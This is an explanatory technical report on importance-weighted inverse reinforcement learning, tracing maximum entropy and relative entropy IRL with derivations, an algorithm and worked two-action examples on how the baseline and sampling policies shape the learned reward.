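# Importance-weighted inverse reinforcement learning from non-expert trajectories

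## Before 2011: rewards from demonstrations, and the sum over all trajectories

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the behaviour of someone who already does the task well. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. The inverse approach is useful when people can demonstrate a skill more easily than they can score it. Driving is the usual example. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) listed some of what a driver trades off, including following distance, pedestrians, speed and not changing lanes too often. They wrote that they could drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for driving well.

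Importance-weighted inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for the case where nobody has a model of how the environment responds to actions. These methods use the expert's demonstrations along with recordings of some different and usually worse behaviour, which they reweight to represent everything the agent might have done. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011) proposed the version this report focuses on in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They built it from existing parts, which this section describes.

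### States, policies, trajectories and feature counts

A Markov decision process formally describes a task that unfolds in steps. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a distribution $d_0$ over starting states, and a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability of reaching $s'$ after taking $a$ in $s$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A reward function $R(s,a)$ scores each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

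One run of the task produces a trajectory $\tau = s_1 a_1 \ldots s_H a_H$, where the number of steps $H$ is the horizon. Its probability under a policy is a product:

$$P(\tau) = d_0(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{H} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\prod_{t=1}^{H-1} T(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The agent determines the factors $\pi$, and the environment determines $d_0$ and $T$. Someone who records an agent they built knows $\pi$ but often does not know $d_0$ or $T$.

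Most of the early work assumes a linear reward, $R(s,a) = \sum_i \theta_i f_i(s,a)$. The designer chooses the features $f_i$, such as whether the car is off the road, and the reward weights $\theta_i$ are unknown. The feature count $f_i^\tau = \sum_t \gamma^t f_i(s_t,a_t)$ is the discounted sum of a feature along a trajectory, and the total reward of the trajectory is $\sum_i \theta_i f_i^\tau$.

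In the toy example used throughout, an agent picks $a$ or $b$ at each of $H$ steps. Choosing $a$ earns a reward of $\theta$, choosing $b$ earns nothing, and rewards are not discounted. The expert picks $a$ nine times in ten. The only feature count is the number of times the agent picks $a$, which averages $0.9H$ for the expert.

### Why the behaviour does not settle the reward

Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can do about as well as the expert without finding the expert's reward. Expected reward is the dot product of the reward weights and the average feature counts. So if a learner's average feature counts lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, the two expected rewards differ by at most $\epsilon$ for any weight vector of length at most 1.

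Recovering the weights themselves is harder. Ng and Russell had already named degeneracy as a key issue in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, since any constant reward, including zero, makes every behaviour optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the reward stays undetermined even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still introduces the subject as ill-posed. Some of this ambiguity is harmless; doubling every reward, for instance, never changes which policy is best. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point to the harmful kind, in which rewards agree wherever the expert went but make different actions optimal in states the expert never visited.

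The toy case shows a second difficulty. If the expert were strictly optimal and $\theta$ were positive, the expert would always pick $a$. An occasional $b$ is optimal only if $\theta$ is zero, but then every behaviour is optimal, so the reward doesn't explain why the expert usually picks $a$. Matching feature counts avoids this problem but is ambiguous, because many kinds of behaviour have the same expected count, $0.9H$. For example, an agent could pick $a$ with probability 0.9 at every step, or it could choose once with that probability and repeat the chosen action for the whole run.

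### Maximum entropy picks one distribution

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) removed this second ambiguity in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with a rule from statistics. The rule selects, from all probability distributions over trajectories that match the expert's feature counts, the one with the highest entropy, $-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\ln P(\tau)$. This distribution adds no preference beyond what the counts require. In the toy case, the rule selects the step-by-step coin because its entropy is about $0.33H$, while the single coin at the start has an entropy of 0.33 however long the run is. Gleave and Toyer also justify the rule on the grounds that the maximum-entropy distribution has the smallest expected log loss if an adversary may choose the true distribution from all those consistent with the data.

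When each action has one certain outcome, the solution is

$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_i \theta_i f_i^\tau\right)}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} \exp\left(\sum_i \theta_i f_i^\tau\right)$$

The weights $\theta$ are the Lagrange multipliers on the matching constraints, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) traces the linear form of the reward to this. Trajectories with equal reward have equal probability, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by $e$. Every feasible trajectory has nonzero probability, so an expert's mistakes are unlikely under the model but do not contradict it. To handle random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied in the transition probabilities, an approximation that Ziebart replaced in later work on causal entropy.

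The partition function $Z(\theta)$ normalises over whole trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the effect with three equally good roads from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. Their model gives each road a probability of one third. A model that normalises separately at each junction gives the separate road one half and the other two one quarter each, only because of where the roads fork.

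Fitting $\theta$ means maximising the probability of the demonstrations. The log-probability of one demonstration is $\sum_i \theta_i f_i^\tau - \ln Z(\theta)$. Differentiating the first part by $\theta_i$ gives the demonstration's feature count. Differentiating $\ln Z$ gives

$$\frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\sum_\tau f_i^\tau \exp\Big(\sum_j \theta_j f_j^\tau\Big) = \sum_\tau P(\tau\mid\theta) f_i^\tau$$

which is the average feature count under the model. Write $\hat f_i$ for the expert's average count, and the gradient for the average demonstration is

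$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = \hat f_i - \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid \theta)\, f_i^\tau$$

The gradient is the expert's feature counts minus the model's. Gradient ascent raises a feature's weight when the expert's count is higher than the model's, and it stops when the counts agree. In the toy case, $Z = (1+e^\theta)^H$ and the model's count is $H e^\theta/(1+e^\theta)$. At $\theta = 0$ the gradient is $0.9H - 0.5H = 0.4H$, so $\theta$ rises until $e^\theta = 9$, or $\theta \approx 2.2$.

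### What the second term costs

One term of the gradient comes directly from the expert's recordings. The other is an average over every trajectory the environment allows, weighted by probabilities that contain $Z(\theta)$, and it changes whenever $\theta$ does. Even with two actions and 50 steps, there are about $10^{15}$ trajectories, too many to list.

A known model rescues the calculation. Ziebart and colleagues worked backwards from the end of the task, with a recursion that gives every state $s$ a partial partition function:

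$$Z_{s,a} = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, e^{R(s)} Z_{s'}, \qquad Z_s = \sum_a Z_{s,a}$$

The ratio $Z_{s,a}/Z_s$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. A forward pass then uses these probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state, starting from the initial state, and multiplies the visits by the features. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the same kind of forward-backward recursion to avoid summing over exponentially many trajectories. In the toy case, the backward pass multiplies by $1+e^\theta$ once per step, so 50 multiplications replace a sum of $10^{15}$ terms. But both passes require $T$.

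In the 2008 application, $T$ was known in advance because it was a road map. Ziebart and colleagues modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as over 300,000 states (road segments) and 900,000 actions (transitions at intersections), all deterministic, and learned the route preferences of 25 taxi drivers from more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces. On 7,403 held-out trips, their model's most likely route shared at least 90% of its distance with the driver's actual route 53% of the time, compared with 43% for a model that assumes drivers take the fastest route. Even with a known $T$, they normalised over a smaller, fixed class of reasonably good routes instead of all routes, for speed and to limit cycles. Researchers have therefore replaced the full sum with a selected set of trajectories since the method was introduced.

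Other methods of the period also required heavy computation, though in a different form. In each round, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the optimal policy for those weights. Each round therefore involves solving a complete reinforcement learning problem, and their bound on the number of rounds grows slightly faster than the number of features. Maximum margin planning, a 2006 alternative, solves a decision process at every gradient step. Gleave and Toyer's version of the maximum-entropy algorithm does the same, because it must compute the model's policy for the current $\theta$ before each update.

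A model-free learner could in principle do the planning by trial and error in the real environment. Boularias and colleagues objected that such learners need many steps to come near the optimum, and the outer loop calls them repeatedly. Learning $T$ from the demonstrations does not look much better as a general solution, because an expert shows only a small part of a large state space, and the average runs over what the agent might do everywhere else. There were exceptions, such as the locally linear helicopter model that Abbeel and others fitted from demonstrations in 2010, but they depended on dynamics simple enough to fit.

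### Importance sampling

The second term is an average, and averages can come from samples. The trouble is that the samples would have to come from $P(\tau\mid\theta)$, and drawing from it is the planning problem again. Importance sampling allows samples from a different distribution $q$, on condition that $q$ gives some probability to everything that $P$ does:

$$\sum_\tau P(\tau) f^\tau = \sum_\tau q(\tau)\,\frac{P(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\, f^\tau \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^N w_n f^{\tau_n}, \qquad w_n = \frac{P(\tau_n)}{q(\tau_n)}$$

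The importance weight $w_n$ is large for trajectories that $q$ produces too rarely and small for those it produces too often.

In the toy case with $H=2$ and $\theta = \ln 9$, the four trajectories $aa$, $ab$, $ba$ and $bb$ have probabilities 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01 under the model, and the true average count of $a$ is 1.8. If the samples come from an agent that picks at random, each trajectory has probability 0.25, and the importance weights are 3.24, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.04. If four runs happen to yield each trajectory once, the estimate is $(3.24\times 2 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0)/4 = 1.8$, which is exactly right. If they yield $aa$ twice, $ab$ once and $bb$ once, the estimate is 3.33, which is impossible because $a$ can occur at most twice in two steps.

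Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of $N$ fixes this. It gives the self-normalised estimate, a weighted average that always lies within the range of the observed values. For the same unlucky draw it is 1.94. More importantly here, any constant factor in the weights cancels from the fraction, so the weights can be $\exp(\sum_i \theta_i f_i^\tau)/q(\tau)$, with no $Z(\theta)$. In the example, the weights 81, 9, 9 and 1 give the same estimate as 3.24, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.04. The self-normalised estimate is biased, but the bias shrinks as $N$ grows. At $N=1$ the estimate is the count of whichever trajectory was drawn, and its average is 1 instead of 1.8.

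The effective sample size measures how much information the reweighting loses. It is $N$ divided by the mean of the squared weights, after the weights are scaled to have mean 1. Equal weights give $N$. The sample that contains each trajectory once gives only $4/2.69 \approx 1.5$, because $aa$ holds 81% of the total weight. Its four recordings therefore carry about as much information as 1.5 trajectories drawn from the model itself.

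A high effective sample size is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures how uneven the weights are among the sampled trajectories and ignores any trajectory that was never sampled. Four random runs miss $aa$ about 32% of the time. If they yield $ab$, $ba$, $bb$ and $bb$, the effective sample size rises to 2.4 while the self-normalised estimate falls to 0.9, half the true value.

Statisticians had used importance sampling to fit maximum-entropy models before anyone tried it on trajectories. In *Fitting Maximum Entropy Models on Large Sample Spaces*, Schofield fitted models of whole sentences, where the sum runs over all possible sentences. He estimated the gradient by importance sampling from one fixed sample. Fitting took a few minutes on a 2006 computer, even with hundreds of thousands of constraints. He found the approach feasible as long as the sampling distribution did not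 too severely under-represent any constrained feature.

### Staying close to the data, and matching with slack

Two further ideas went into the 2011 method. The first concerns how far a learner should move from the behaviour that produced its data. Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, were working on ordinary reinforcement learning, with a known reward. They warned that choosing a new policy purely by its estimated return favours biased solutions, which write off states where the data happen to contain only bad actions. Their remedy was to maximise return under a limit on the relative entropy between the new distribution $p$ over states and actions and the observed one, $q$:

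$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{s,a} p(s,a)\ln\frac{p(s,a)}{q(s,a)} \le \epsilon$$

Relative entropy is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as $p$ puts more probability where $q$ has little. In the resulting policy, the probability of an action is proportional to $q(s,a)\exp(\delta(s,a)/\eta)$, where $\delta$ measures how much better the action is than the state's estimated value and $\eta$ is a multiplier that the optimisation sets. This has the same exponential form as the maximum-entropy model, but multiplied by the reference distribution $q$.

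Such an update keeps the strengths and gaps of its reference. When Peters and colleagues used it to choose among strokes in simulated robot table tennis, learning from an initial policy that succeeded about 24% of the time could converge prematurely at a success rate of about 39%, while learning from a better initial policy reached as much as 59%.

The other idea is older and deals with noise in the demonstrations. Feature counts averaged over a few runs are only estimates, so a model forced to match them exactly also fits the noise. *Maximum Entropy Distribution Estimation with Generalized Regularization* (Dudík and Schapire, 2006) gives a general treatment of maximum-entropy problems with relaxed constraints. In the simplest version, each model average need only fall within a margin $\epsilon_i$ of the measured one. As Ziebart and colleagues noted, this is equivalent to subtracting a penalty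 $\sum_i \epsilon_i|\theta_i|$ from the exact-matching objective. Features with more uncertain counts, given wider margins, are then penalized more for large weights.

In the toy case, suppose the demonstrations determine the expert's rate of picking $a$ only to within 0.05. The highest-entropy model within that margin picks $a$ 85% of the time, and $\theta$ drops from 2.2 to about 1.7. Boularias and colleagues kept this margin around the feature counts and minimised the relative entropy of the model's trajectory distribution with respect to that of a baseline policy.

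## 2011: relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, step by step

Boularias and colleagues consider every trajectory of a fixed horizon $H$ and look for a probability distribution $P$ over all of them. They measure $P$ against a reference distribution $Q$, which describes how often each trajectory would occur if an agent followed the baseline policy in the real environment. Of all the distributions whose feature counts come close enough to the expert's, they want the one nearest to $Q$:

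$$\min_P \sum_\tau P(\tau)\ln\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)}$$

subject to

$$\Big|\sum_\tau P(\tau) f_i^\tau - \hat f_i\Big| \le \epsilon_i \ \text{ for every feature } i, \qquad \sum_\tau P(\tau)=1, \qquad P(\tau)\ge 0$$

The constraints involve only feature counts, so the expert does not have to be optimal. An expert who picks $b$ one time in ten has a count of $0.9H$.

The reference distribution works as a default. Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization and an Application to Species Distribution Modeling*, describe such a default as the distribution one would choose with no sample data. With a uniform default, minimising relative entropy is the same as maximising entropy. With any other default, the designer adds an assumption, made before seeing the expert, about how an agent behaves. For a robot, the default might come from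 its existing controller.

### Solving for the trajectory distribution

Each feature count has an upper limit and a lower limit, so it needs two Lagrange multipliers. Let $\mu_i \ge 0$ go with the upper limit and $\nu_i \ge 0$ with the lower one, and write $m_i = \sum_\tau P(\tau) f_i^\tau$ for the model's count. The limits then contribute

$$\sum_i \mu_i (m_i - \hat f_i - \epsilon_i) + \sum_i \nu_i(\hat f_i - m_i - \epsilon_i)$$

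to the Lagrangian. If $\epsilon_i$ is positive, a count cannot sit at both limits at once, so at the solution at least one of the two multipliers is zero. Define $\theta_i = \nu_i - \mu_i$. Then $\mu_i + \nu_i = |\theta_i|$, and the whole Lagrangian takes the form that Boularias and colleagues give:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\tau P(\tau)\ln\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)} - \sum_i \theta_i (m_i - \hat f_i) - \sum_i |\theta_i|\epsilon_i + \eta\Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau) - 1\Big)$$

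The multiplier $\eta$ enforces that the probabilities sum to one, and the multipliers $\theta_i$ are the reward weights. A positive $\theta_i$ means that the lower limit is active, so without it the feature would appear less often than the margin allows. A negative $\theta_i$ means that the upper limit is active, so without it the feature would appear too often.

Setting the derivative with respect to a single $P(\tau)$ to zero gives

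$$\ln\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)} + 1 - \sum_i\theta_i f_i^\tau + \eta = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\tau) = Q(\tau)\exp\Big(\sum_i \theta_i f_i^\tau - \eta - 1\Big)$$

The probabilities must sum to one, which fixes $\exp(\eta+1)$. This constant is the partition function, and the model is

$$P(\tau\mid\theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\,Q(\tau)\exp\Big(\sum_i\theta_i f_i^\tau\Big), \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_\tau Q(\tau)\exp\Big(\sum_i\theta_i f_i^\tau\Big)$$

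The exponential is positive, so the constraint $P(\tau)\ge 0$ holds automatically. Compared with the maximum-entropy model, the only new factor is $Q(\tau)$, which makes $Z(\theta)$ the average of the exponentiated reward under the baseline. When all the weights are zero, $Z$ is 1 and the model equals the baseline. Reward shifts probability between trajectories, but where $Q(\tau)$ is zero, $P(\tau)$ stays zero however large the reward.

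### The dual function and its slope

Substituting the solution back into the Lagrangian leaves a function of the reward weights alone, called the dual:

$$g(\theta) = \sum_i \theta_i \hat f_i - \ln Z(\theta) - \sum_i |\theta_i|\epsilon_i$$

The dual has one unknown per feature, whereas the original problem had one per trajectory. Apart from a constant, the first two terms are the average log-probability of the demonstrations under the model. The third is the penalty on large weights that comes with the margins. Dudík and colleagues point out that this penalty can be interpreted in Bayesian terms as a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. They show that the penalty tends to produce weights that are exactly zero and stay zero under small changes in the data.

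The dual is concave because the second derivative of $\ln Z$ is the variance of the feature count under the model, and a variance is never negative. Gradient ascent therefore cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum. Dudík and colleagues also prove that the largest value of the dual equals the smallest value of the original problem. They show that, even when no finite weights reach that value, any sequence of weights whose dual values approach it yields distributions that approach the one solution.

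The absolute values put a kink in $g$ wherever a weight is zero, so Boularias and colleagues use a subgradient, which extends the gradient to such points:

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial\theta_i} = \hat f_i - \sum_\tau P(\tau\mid\theta) f_i^\tau - \alpha_i\epsilon_i, \qquad \alpha_i = 1 \text{ if } \theta_i\ge 0, \text{ and } -1 \text{ otherwise}$$

Without the last term, this is the maximum-entropy gradient, the expert's count minus the model's. The last term always pulls the weight towards zero. Suppose the expert's count exceeds the model's by 0.3 and the margin is 0.5. The correct weight is zero, since the model already lies within the margin. The rule above gives a slope of $-0.2$ at zero, but after a small step down it gives $+0.8$. With a constant step size, the weight keeps moving back and forth around zero. It settles there only if the steps shrink.

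### How the dynamics cancel

The sum over all trajectories is still there, and it still contains transition probabilities that nobody knows. Boularias and colleagues deal with it by splitting $Q$ into what the environment does and what the baseline policy does:

$$Q(\tau) = D(\tau)\,U(\tau), \qquad D(\tau) = d_0(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{H-1}T(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}), \qquad U(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{H}U(a_t\mid s_t)$$

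Now let an agent follow some sampling policy $\pi$ in the same environment and record $N$ trajectories. Each one occurs with probability $D(\tau)\pi(\tau)$, where $\pi(\tau)$ is the product of the policy's action probabilities. The importance weight that makes such a sample stand for the model is

$$\frac{P(\tau\mid\theta)}{D(\tau)\pi(\tau)} = \frac{D(\tau)\,U(\tau)\exp\left(\sum_i\theta_i f_i^\tau\right)}{Z(\theta)\,D(\tau)\,\pi(\tau)} = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\,\frac{U(\tau)}{\pi(\tau)}\exp\Big(\sum_i\theta_i f_i^\tau\Big)$$

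The unknown $D(\tau)$ appears above and below the line and drops out. One copy survives inside $Z(\theta)$, but the same samples estimate that too:

$$Z(\theta) \approx \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N \frac{U(\tau_n)}{\pi(\tau_n)}\exp\Big(\sum_i\theta_i f_i^{\tau_n}\Big)$$

As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, an estimate of this kind is unbiased as long as the sampling distribution gives every trajectory a positive probability. Dividing one estimate by the other yields the self-normalised estimate, and the subgradient becomes

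$$\frac{\partial\hat g}{\partial\theta_i} = \hat f_i - \frac{\sum_n w_n f_i^{\tau_n}}{\sum_n w_n} - \alpha_i\epsilon_i, \qquad w_n = \frac{U(\tau_n)}{\pi(\tau_n)}\exp\Big(\sum_j\theta_j f_j^{\tau_n}\Big)$$

Anyone who has the recordings and knows both policies can compute this formula. The environment's random outcomes still affect the result through the recordings, because transitions that happen often also appear often among the samples.

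In his earlier work on sentences, Schofield could calculate the probability of every sample under the distribution that produced it. Nobody can do that for a trajectory in an unknown environment, so the 2011 method relies on $D$ cancelling. This requires the recordings to come from the environment that $Q$ describes. Samples from a heavier car, or from races with a different mix of starting positions, would have a different $D$, which would not cancel with the one in $Q$.

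With a fixed set of recordings, the estimated subgradient is the exact subgradient of an estimated dual, in which the sample average replaces $Z(\theta)$. This estimated dual is also concave, so it is as easy to optimise as the original. Running the method on $N$ recordings therefore solves the original problem exactly, but as if those $N$ trajectories were the only possible ones and $U/\pi$ gave their relative frequencies. The difficulty is whether this weighted sample represents the full set of trajectories well.

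### The algorithm

1. Compute the feature counts of each expert demonstration and average them to get $\hat f_i$.
2. Choose the baseline policy $U$ and the margins $\epsilon_i$.
3. Run the sampling policy $N$ times. For each recorded trajectory, store its feature counts and the ratio $r_n = \prod_t U(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$.
4. Set all reward weights $\theta_i$ to zero.
5. Give each recorded trajectory the importance weight $w_n = r_n\exp(\sum_i\theta_i f_i^{\tau_n})$.
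6. Estimate the model's feature counts as the weighted averages $\sum_n w_n f_i^{\tau_n}/\sum_n w_n$.
7. Subtract these from the expert's counts, subtract $\alpha_i\epsilon_i$, and move each $\theta_i$ by a small step in proportion to the result.
8. Repeat steps 5 to 7 until the reward weights stop changing.
9. Give the reward $\sum_i\theta_i f_i(s,a)$ to a planner or a reinforcement learning algorithm to get a policy.

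Only steps 3 and 9 might need access to the environment. Each pass through steps 5 to 7 reuses the same recordings and changes only the exponential factor, so it takes about $N$ multiplications per feature. Earlier methods had to solve a planning problem at this point. In practice it helps to store the logarithms of the importance weights and subtract the largest before exponentiating. This prevents overflow, and the common factor this introduces cancels in step 6.

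### Two steps, four trajectories

In the two-action example with $H=2$, the expert picks $a$ nine times in ten, so the expert's average count of $a$ is 1.8. The baseline and sampling policies both pick each action half the time, and the margin is zero. Suppose the four recorded runs are $aa$, $ab$, $ba$ and $bb$, with counts of 2, 1, 1 and 0. Since $U$ and $\pi$ are the same, every ratio $r_n$ is 1 and the importance weights are $e^{2\theta}$, $e^\theta$, $e^\theta$ and 1.

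At $\theta = 0$ all four runs weigh the same, and the estimated model count is $(2+1+1+0)/4 = 1$. The gradient is 0.8. A step of size 1 moves $\theta$ to 0.8, and the next moves it to 1.22:

| $\theta$ | Weight of $aa$ | Weight of $ab$ and of $ba$ | Weight of $bb$ | Estimated count | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 4.95 | 2.23 | 1 | 1.38 | 0.42 |
| 1.22 | 11.5 | 3.39 | 1 | 1.54 | 0.26 |
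| $\ln 9\approx 2.20$ | 81 | 9 | 1 | 1.80 | 0 |

The ascent ends at $\theta=\ln 9$, where the estimated count is $(81\times2+9+9+0)/100 = 1.8$. Progress slows because the slope of the gradient is the variance of the count, which falls from 0.5 to 0.18 during the ascent. Near the solution, each step of size 1 removes about 18% of the remaining error.

The duality result holds in this example. The partition function is the baseline's average of the exponentiated reward, $100/4 = 25$, so the dual is $1.8\ln 9 - \ln 25 \approx 0.736$. This equals the relative entropy of the model's probabilities (0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01) with respect to the baseline's, which are 1/4 each.

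Four random runs include one of each kind only about 9% of the time. If they are instead $aa$, $aa$, $ab$ and $bb$, the gradient reaches zero at $\theta\approx 1.21$, little more than half the right value. The duplicate $aa$ makes a high count seem more likely under random behavior than it is, so a smaller $\theta$ is enough to match the expert. If no run is $aa$, the estimate can never reach 1.8 and $\theta$ grows without limit.

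### How wide to make the margins

Boularias and colleagues set the margins with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of $n$ independent, bounded values is likely to stray from its true mean. For $n$ demonstrations their formula is

$$\epsilon_i = \sqrt{\frac{-\ln(1-\delta)}{2n}}\;\frac{\gamma^{H+1}-1}{\gamma-1}\,\Big(\max_{s,a}f_i(s,a)-\min_{s,a}f_i(s,a)\Big)$$

The factors after the square root are an upper limit on how much the feature count can vary from one trajectory to the next.

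"Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes $\delta$ inconsistently. It introduces $\delta$ as a "confidence probability", which matches the formula. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that an average count exceeds its true value by more than $\epsilon_i$ is at most $1-\delta$, so $\delta=0.95$ leaves at most a 5% chance of error. But the paper later calls $\delta$ an upper bound on the probability that the model's counts differ from the expert's true counts by more than $2\epsilon$, which makes it a failure probability. A reader who follows this description and enters 0.05 gets margins 7.6 times narrower than at 0.95.

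This difference can determine whether the method learns anything. Suppose ten demonstrations of the two-step task contain 18 choices of $a$ out of 20. With no discounting, the middle factor is $H+1=3$. Entering $\delta=0.05$ gives a margin of 0.15, so the model must reach a count of 1.65, and $\theta$ is about 1.5. Entering $\delta=0.95$, the reading that matches the formula, gives a margin of 1.16. The baseline's count of 1 is then within the margin of the expert's 1.8, so the nearest permitted distribution is the baseline, $\theta$ is zero, and the method learns nothing from the demonstrations.

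Dudík and colleagues use $\delta$ consistently as a failure probability. For $k$ features with values between 0 and 1, their margin is $\sqrt{\ln(2k/\delta)/(2n)}$. The 2 in the numerator allows for errors in both directions, and the $k$ makes the guarantee hold for all features at once, which the 2011 formula does not do. The margin grows slowly with $k$ because $k$ is inside a logarithm. Going from 3 features to 290 widens it by about 40% at $\delta = 0.05$.

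Margins like these are wide because they have to hold in the worst case. In their experiments, Dudík and colleagues instead set each margin to the feature's estimated standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$, times a single tunable constant. In the two-step task the standard deviation of the count is about 0.42, so with a constant of 1 and ten demonstrations the margin would be 0.13 and $\theta$ about 1.6.

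The margins also limit the gap in total reward between the model and the demonstrations. If the model's counts lie within $\epsilon_i$ of the demonstrated ones, the two total rewards differ by at most $\sum_i\epsilon_i|\theta_i|$. Boularias and colleagues state this as a bound on the gap to the expert, but their own $2\epsilon$ implies a bound twice as large for the expert's true average. Both bounds use the learned reward weights, so they limit the gap only under the learned reward.

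### The baseline is part of the answer

In the example so far, the baseline policy and the sampling policy were the same coin flip. They serve different purposes, and changing one has different effects from changing the other.

Suppose first that the baseline picks $a$ 80% of the time, and the expert and the four recordings are the same as before. The baseline gives the four trajectories probabilities of 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, while the sampling policy still gives each 0.25, so the ratios $U/\pi$ are 2.56, 0.64, 0.64 and 0.16. The gradient is zero at $e^\theta = 2.25$, where the importance weights are 12.96, 1.44, 1.44 and 0.16. These are in the proportion 81 to 9 to 9 to 1, as before. The model describes the same behaviour, but $\theta$ has dropped from 2.20 to 0.81.

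For this task there is a simple rule. The odds of $a$ under the model are the baseline's odds multiplied by $e^\theta$, and they have to equal the expert's odds of 9 to 1:

| How often the baseline picks $a$ | Log-odds of $a$ under the baseline | Learned $\theta$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.81 | 2.20 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
| 95% | 2.94 | −0.75 | 2.20 |

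If the baseline picks $a$ 95% of the time and the expert picks it 90% of the time, the method gives $a$ a lower reward than the alternatives, even though the expert usually picks it. The calculation is correct, because the reward accounts for how the expert differs from the baseline, and the expert picks $a$ less often. A learned $\theta$ therefore means little without its baseline.

This matters for step 9 of the algorithm. The last column of the table is constant because the model's full score for a trajectory is $\sum_i\theta_i f_i^\tau + \ln U(\tau)$, so the log-probability under the baseline acts as one more reward feature whose weight is fixed at 1. A planner that maximises $\sum_i\theta_i f_i^\tau$ alone ignores this feature, and would always pick $a$ for the first two baselines, have no preference for the third, and always pick $b$ for the fourth. Boularias and colleagues evaluate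 a learned reward by finding the optimal policy for it. This is harmless for a uniform baseline, because $\ln U(\tau)$ is then the same for every trajectory of the same length, but not in general.

Some methods keep the default explicitly in the objective. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* describes a 2010 approach by Dvijotham and Todorov for linearly solvable Markov decision processes. These have passive dynamics, meaning the way the state evolves if the agent does not intervene. The cost of a step is a state cost plus the relative entropy between the transitions under the policy and the passive ones. This penalizes every departure from the default, so it is clear that the state cost is not the whole objective. Adding to the learned reward a similar penalty for departing from $U$ would restore what the planner in step 9 loses.

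A uniform baseline policy seems the neutral choice, and with it the relative entropy method reduces to maximum entropy. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives both methods as the same minimisation with different references. The maximum-entropy model stays close to the transition dynamics alone, while the relative entropy model stays close to both the dynamics and a baseline policy. The derivation also gives a firmer basis to the 2008 formula for random outcomes, which Ziebart and colleagues had reached by a heuristic argument, by showing that it is the exact solution to this minimisation problem.

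The two methods coincide for a uniform baseline if all trajectories have the same length. Otherwise the uniform baseline favours shorter trajectories. With two actions, it gives a two-step trajectory a factor of $1/4$ and a three-step trajectory a factor of $1/8$, so each additional step has the same effect as subtracting $\ln 2\approx0.69$ from the reward, before the expert's behaviour has any influence. A feature with the value 1 at every step could offset this penalty, because its count would be the length of the trajectory. At a fixed horizon, the feature's count is the same on every trajectory, so it cancels from the model and the data cannot determine its weight.

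The same paper presents the minimisation as a way to resolve the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning, because it leads to a unique set of reward weights. The weights are unique for a given baseline, but the four rows of the table give four solutions for one expert, so part of the ambiguity has moved to the choice of baseline.

### The sampling policy is part of the estimate

With the uniform baseline again, but a sampling policy that picks $a$ 80% of the time, 25 runs produce on average 16 of $aa$, four of $ab$, four of $ba$ and one of $bb$. At $\theta=\ln 9$, the importance weight is 31.6 for each $aa$, 14.1 for each $ab$ or $ba$, and 6.25 for $bb$. The total weights for the four types are 506, 56, 56 and 6.25, again in the proportion 81 to 9 to 9 to 1. The estimated count is 1.8 and the learned $\theta$ is still $\ln 9$, because the ratio $U/\pi$ corrects for the sampling policy's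 preference for $a$.

The sampling policy changes how noisy the estimate is but not its target. The 25 runs have an effective sample size of about 22, compared with about 9 for 25 runs of a random agent, because a policy that favours $a$ is closer to the fitted model. This difference can grow with the horizon.

Descriptions of the method do not always distinguish the baseline policy from the sampling policy. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) has the learner compute the reference distribution by sampling trajectories with the baseline policy, which is the special case $U=\pi$. It also describes an uninformed baseline as one that effectively leads to a uniform distribution over trajectories, which is true if transitions are deterministic. If they are random, a uniform policy still produces likely transitions more often than unlikely ones. The 2011 paper allows an arbitrary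 sampling policy in the derivation and reports a uniform one for its racetrack test, but does not specify the baseline used with it.

### Recordings from an unknown policy

Computing the ratio $U(\tau)/\pi(\tau)$ requires the probability that the sampling policy gave to each action it took. A log of other people's driving does not contain these probabilities.

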